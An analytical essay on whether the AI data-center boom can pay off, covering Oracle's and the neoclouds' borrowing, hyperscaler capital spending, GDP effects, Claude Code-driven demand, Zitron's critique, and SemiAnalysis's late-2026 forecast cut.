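Oracle has taken the largest risk on OpenAI. In October 2025, O'Laughlin described Oracle's borrowing with some admiration, because the company had won business that a more cautious Microsoft had let go. He also noted that Oracle was pushing its free cash flow below zero to take on that business.

The borrowing looked worse by the following summer. Oracle's free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and in July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years from 2027, or about $60 billion a year. Patterson and Mallaby put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $40 billion in August, and The Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI's revenue would therefore have to grow further just to match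 its payments to Oracle, and the company has many other expenses.

Oracle may also face a new competitor. O'Laughlin's firm, SemiAnalysis, called Meta's move into selling computing "a massive blow" to Oracle, since few other companies can finance large clusters for customers who don't want multi-year contracts.

Some of the smaller borrowers may be safer than they look. CoreWeave, a neocloud, signs up a customer before it buys the chips, and it obtained an $8.5 billion credit agreement in 2026. Critics object that it borrows for five years against chips that may not last that long. According to Mallaby, used AI chips sell for about half their original price after three years. If a neocloud borrowed the full price and repaid it evenly over five years, it would still owe 40 percent after three years, so the chips would cover the debt. If the chips instead lost all their value evenly over four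 years, they would be worth only 25 percent of their original price at that point, too little to cover the debt. In either case, the customer's contract protects the lender as long as the customer can pay. Amazon can, but OpenAI's ability to pay is less certain.

O'Laughlin thought that individual failures would not end the boom. The summary of his essay mentions that Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns failed in 2008 while JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs survived. The example is strange because Lehman's failure set off a panic and the survivors took money from the government. Mallaby uses the same two failures to argue that one weak company can endanger sound ones. In a Bank of America survey, almost 40 percent of fund managers named hyperscaler capex as the most likely source of a debt market crisis.

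A repeat of 2008 seems unlikely. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Patterson and Mallaby that the banks that failed had leverage of more than 30 times and relied on very short-term funding. The private credit funds that finance many data centers have leverage of one to two times, and insurers' liabilities run for decades. Apollo is a large private lender and has an interest in making this argument, but the differences are real. They make AI losses less likely to spread through the banking system, though they offer much less protection to Oracle's bondholders.

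### Share prices and the wider economy

O'Laughlin called borrowing by Meta and Google "rocket fuel for the next stage of the AI trade". The borrowing is certainly good for the companies that sell them chips. Its effect on the borrowers' own shares is less clear, because capital spending uses cash that shareholders might otherwise receive.

Suppose a company generates $100 billion a year in operating cash flow and spends $30 billion on capex, which leaves free cash flow of $70 billion. If free cash flow grows by 4 percent a year forever and investors require a return of 9 percent, the company is worth $1.4 trillion. If it instead has to spend $60 billion a year on capex to stay competitive, its free cash flow falls to $40 billion, which would have to grow by about 6.1 percent a year forever to justify the same price. A company that becomes more capital-intensive therefore has to persuade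 investors that it will grow faster if it is to keep its valuation.

Investors were more skeptical in 2026. On July 23, the seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value after Alphabet and Tesla reported strong revenue growth but negative free cash flow, according to Feng.

O'Laughlin was right that the boom would last, but spending followed his forecast much more closely than share prices did. Nearly 14 months after his interview, the hyperscalers were still raising their spending, and in November Furman still described a stock market boom. But the main share indexes had not surged as they did in 1999. Patterson's figures imply that the Nasdaq rose by roughly 15 to 20 percent between the September 2025 rate cut and August 2026. It rose by more than 50 percent over the same length of time after the 1998 cut.

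The boom has also done less for the American economy than its size suggests. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman found that building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Investment in data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of this was spent on imports, which don't add to GDP. The effect is too small to explain much of the 3.8 percent growth that O'Laughlin cited in 2025.

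Rising share prices make people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6 percent of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, so much of this gain depends on a few share prices.

Furman's simulation suggests that if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". In the model, a bust is roughly the boom in reverse, only faster. But a bust could also set off a chain of defaults from OpenAI to Oracle and its lenders, which has no equivalent in a boom, so the damage could be worse than the model implies.

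## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

A rough calculation, which is not O'Laughlin's, illustrates how much revenue the data centers need. Suppose companies spend $700 billion in one year, close to the four hyperscalers' plans for 2026. The assets last five years, and investors require a 10 percent annual return. Each year, the companies must recover $140 billion of the cost and earn $70 billion for investors, a total of $210 billion after running costs. If they keep 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs, they need $350 billion in revenue a year. If the assets last only three years, they need about $506 billion a year.

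The calculation slightly overstates the revenue needed, because it counts 10 percent of the whole outlay every year even though the companies recover part of their money each year. Allowing for that lowers the five-year figure to about $308 billion, and allowing for buildings that last much longer than five years would lower it further. But $350 billion a year covers only one year's spending. If the companies spent $700 billion every year, they would soon have five years' worth of equipment running at once and would need $1.75 trillion a year in revenue. The spending forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* are higher than $700 billion, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

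### O'Laughlin's earlier ideas about revenue

In Latent Space's *Claude Code for Finance + The Global Memory Shortage* (2026), a podcast interview, O'Laughlin recalled his first big argument about AI, from an essay he wrote around 2020. He argued that demand for computing would grow quickly because AI models improved when developers used more of it, while the end of Moore's law would slow the growth of supply. He concluded that the chipmaker Nvidia was "pretty much the only one who's going to benefit". He was right about Nvidia, but his argument is no reason to expect good returns for Nvidia's customers, who pay the high prices.

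His newsletter gave a reason to expect worse returns from AI than from software. The Machine Behind AI's *Macro Framework* reports his argument that the era of software with zero marginal cost is ending. A software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses electricity, chips and cooling. In the calculation above, if the companies kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 60, they would need $525 billion a year instead of $350 billion.

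The hyperscalers invested before they had proof of revenue. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach quotes Sundar Pichai telling investors in 2024 that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting.

By October 2025, O'Laughlin thought OpenAI could make its money from shopping. According to TBPN Digest, he expected AI agents to buy travel, groceries and other goods for people, with OpenAI taking 1 to 3 percent of each sale. But even at 3 percent, OpenAI would have to handle $3.3 trillion of purchases to earn $100 billion. In December he said Amazon would not share its shopping revenue with OpenAI, because it earns more than $60 billion a year from advertising to people who search for products on its site. In February 2026, agents accounted for only around 0.01 percent of American checkouts on Shopify, a platform for online stores. By then, O'Laughlin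 thought another source of AI revenue was much more promising.

### Claude Code as a source of demand

Claude Code is an agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the program reads the relevant files, makes a plan and carries it out. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, February 2026) estimated that it was writing 4 percent of the public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers store their work, and forecast that its share would pass 20 percent by the end of the year.

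They called it an inflection point because they thought it would spread far beyond programming. They argued that most information work consists of reading material, applying knowledge to it, writing something and checking the result, and that Claude Code had shown an agent could do all of this for software. More than a billion people do information work, which the article values at $15 trillion. O'Laughlin told TBPN that he expected businesses to be the paying customers. As agents do more work, they need more computing, and the article predicted that a shortage of computing would limit Anthropic's growth.

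The article compares an AI agent subscription costing $6 to $7 a day with an American knowledge worker costing $350 to $500 a day, and concludes that the agent returns 10 to 30 times its price. To do that, the agent would have to take over between an eighth and just over half of the worker's day, which is believable for a programmer but more doubtful for many other workers.

This return also goes to the customer, and the subscription can still be a poor business for the seller. At $200 a month, earning $350 billion a year would require about 146 million subscribers, or roughly one in eight of the world's information workers. At $20 a month, the price of the basic plan, it would require more subscribers than there are information workers.

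Some customers will pay far more. O'Laughlin had outgrown the $200 plan and was paying by use, and he told Latent Space that the tool was worth $20,000 to $30,000 a year to him. At $25,000 each, 14 million users would be enough. Dylan Patel said in an interview, reported by 张 in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, that O'Laughlin's firm, SemiAnalysis, was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025, $4 million by the end of January and $11 million by the summer. That is about $120,000 for each of its 90 employees. A firm that sells AI research is hardly typical, but its actual payments are better evidence of demand than an estimate of the size of the market.

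O'Laughlin said the tool made mistakes "all the time", like a junior analyst, and did not yet learn from experience in the way that turns a junior analyst into an expert. He said the people spending a trillion dollars were counting on that kind of learning, and "it better happen". Without it, agents would still make experts more productive, but that is a smaller market than doing the experts' jobs.

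The article also predicted that Anthropic would far outgrow OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic pulled ahead, with annualized revenue above $50 billion by July, according to Patel, while OpenAI's was still about $40 billion in August. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full, as Axios reported in October.

### Amazon and Microsoft

In October 2025, O'Laughlin thought Amazon was in a weak position and expected Microsoft, which was then cautious, to return to heavy spending. By December he preferred Amazon. According to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis's Doug O'Laughlin* (2025), a machine-generated summary, this was because Amazon could open 5 to 6 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026, while Oracle, CoreWeave and others were behind schedule.

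When Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would spend $200 billion that year, a TBPN host wondered whether the number was a bluff. O'Laughlin said Amazon would spend it. Its Rainier data centers, built for Anthropic, were growing much faster than other companies' projects, nearly all of which were delayed. Amazon later raised its plan, so he was right about the spending, though that doesn't yet show the money was well spent.

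He took the opposite view of Microsoft. In the Claude Code article, SemiAnalysis admitted that it had wrongly predicted faster revenue growth there. Microsoft had kept many of its new chips for its own research and for Copilot, its AI assistant, instead of renting them out through Azure, its cloud business.

O'Laughlin thought that Microsoft's Azure and Office businesses were in conflict. Azure grows by renting computers to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents could make Excel and the rest of Office unnecessary. He compared this to Rome paying barbarians to fight for it. If Microsoft kept those computers to improve Copilot, Azure would grow more slowly, and much of Microsoft's share price depended on Azure.

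O'Laughlin told TBPN on February 6, "Microsoft's not in the race, bro." Less than three weeks later he softened this, telling Latent Space he wouldn't say Microsoft was completely out of the race. But he called its decision to step back from OpenAI's expansion "the biggest blunder of all time". In his view, Microsoft paused data center leasing too early and let Oracle take the business, even though Microsoft could borrow as cheaply as the US government. He put its borrowing advantage over Oracle at about two percentage points a year.

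Cheap borrowing is a fairly small advantage, and it would not have protected Microsoft from a glut. In the opening calculation, lowering the required return from 10 to 8 percent reduces the revenue needed from $350 billion to $327 billion, whereas shortening the life of the equipment to three years raises it by more than $150 billion.

"Not in the race" was also too harsh. Azure's revenue grew by 41 percent in a year, according to *The AI Demand Bubble*, Ed Zitron's summer 2026 attack on the hyperscalers' spending. O'Laughlin thought Microsoft had held back partly to protect its return on capital. Whether holding back was a mistake depends on the returns its rivals eventually earn, which nobody will know for several years.

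O'Laughlin also changed his mind about Oracle's borrowing. He admired it in October, but in February he called the company irresponsible for issuing so much debt at once, although he still thought it could pay.

### Deflation and the end of the shortage

During the same weeks, O'Laughlin suggested that AI might cause deflation, a general fall in prices, though he called this worry "a complete crackpot theory." TBPN Digest's *Doug O'Laughlin* (2026), another machine-made summary, gives his example of knowledge work whose price falls from $100 today to $20 within a few years. Railroads took about 50 years to build, but people can download an AI agent immediately, so prices could fall everywhere at once, before governments were ready.

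O'Laughlin meant this mainly as a warning about the economy, but it is also a problem for investors. If the price of information work fell by 80 percent and people bought no more of it, the $15 trillion market would shrink to $3 trillion. Companies spending $700 billion a year on data centers would then need more than half of that market to earn their required return. O'Laughlin thought people would likely buy far more work at the lower price, which would help these companies a lot, but he said he did not know what the extra work would be worth. Deflation would also hurt anyone who had borrowed to build data centers, because debts stay the same in dollars when prices and incomes fall.

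O'Laughlin expects the shortage of computing to end eventually. He told Latent Space that supply and demand "will cross one day" and that nobody knows when. He said bubbles happen because people decide that something must be built at any price and only later notice how high the price was.

O'Laughlin's favorite precedent by then was the railroads, which went through three booms and busts in about 45 years. He expected AI to go through several cycles too, but faster. He said AI spending had about reached the level of the railroad boom, when investment was 4.8 percent of national output. That was an exaggeration, since Furman's later estimate for data centers and their equipment is about half that share.

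### Zitron's objection

Zitron thinks the demand is mostly an illusion. He argues that most of the hyperscalers' AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which cannot pay their bills without outside money, much of it from the hyperscalers themselves. He cites a Barclays estimate that the two labs account for 73 percent of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026 and a Wells Fargo estimate of at least 70 percent for Microsoft. UBS expects the labs to provide 28 percent of all Google Cloud revenue in 2026 and almost half in 2027. Barclays expects Amazon to take in $8.5 billion in AI revenue from other customers in a year when it plans to spend $220 billion.

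The exact shares are uncertain. UBS separately estimates 59 percent for Amazon, and SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix* says that most of Amazon's AI business is selling the use of models, billed by the amount of text they process. That is hard to reconcile with either bank's figure. But Zitron is clearly right that the revenue is concentrated. Microsoft responds that 90 percent of its cloud revenue comes from outside the two labs, but this is weak evidence against him because its "cloud" includes Office subscriptions and part of LinkedIn.

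Demand can be concentrated and still be real. OpenAI and Anthropic buy computing partly to serve their own customers, so the main question is whether those customers pay enough. Zitron puts the hyperscalers' investments in the two labs at $77 billion in total. By the estimates he quotes, the labs pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft about that much in a single year, so the investments can't account for the revenue for long.

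Anthropic is the strongest counterexample to Zitron's argument. Patel said that it had positive free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 and a gross margin above 70 percent, meaning that more than 70 percent of revenue was left after the direct cost of serving customers. The bank estimates are consistent with this, since they put Anthropic's 2026 payments to Amazon and Google at about $36 billion, which annualized revenue of more than $50 billion would cover. Zitron says that Anthropic was not profitable but gives no figures to show it. However, one good quarter is a short record, and a company can have positive cash flow for a while because its customers pay early.

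His objection is much stronger against OpenAI, which expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its payments to the hyperscalers therefore depend on investors.

The other common reply is that cloud revenue is growing. That growth shows that the new computers are in use, but they may still not pay for themselves. Zitron adds up analysts' estimates for fiscal 2027 and gets about $304 billion of AI revenue at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By the opening calculation, those three companies need about $295 billion a year to repay their 2026 spending alone, and about $570 billion to repay their spending from 2024 to 2026. Some of that spending was not for AI, so the true gap is smaller, but the estimated revenue, though growing fast, is still well short of what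 they need to repay all three years.

### The slowdown in late 2026

In the fall, growth at the AI labs slowed. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue, about $50 billion, had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", and two months is a short time. But the company has signed contracts on the assumption that its revenue will be much higher, so even a pause of a few months matters.

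SemiAnalysis had already responded in November by cutting its forecast of worldwide spending on accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) in 2030 from $1.531 trillion to $923 billion, according to TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*. It also cut its forecasts for 2028 by 28 percent and for 2029 by 41 percent.

EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut mainly to the leading labs adding less new annualized revenue in the third quarter and to builders finding it harder to raise money, especially for projects not backed by a hyperscaler. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centers mattered less. As recently as July, in the SemiAnalysis article *How to Price a GPU Loan*, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) had expected more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029.

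The new forecast is much lower than the old one, but it does not predict a crash. Spending would still grow by about 10 percent a year between 2028 and 2030, roughly half the rate in the old forecast, and SemiAnalysis still expects more revenue at the labs than most analysts do. The firm cut its 2030 estimate of Nvidia's computing revenue by 66 percent, partly because Nvidia sells more to small neoclouds. It left its 2027 and 2028 outlook for Amazon's Trainium chips unchanged, which fits O'Laughlin's preference for Amazon.

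The firm made the forecast, though, and neither EconoTimes nor TMTPost quotes O'Laughlin on it. In February he said that demand would not outrun supply forever and asked where all the money would come from. Those statements are consistent with the cut, but he gave no date for a slowdown, so they don't amount to a prediction of this one.
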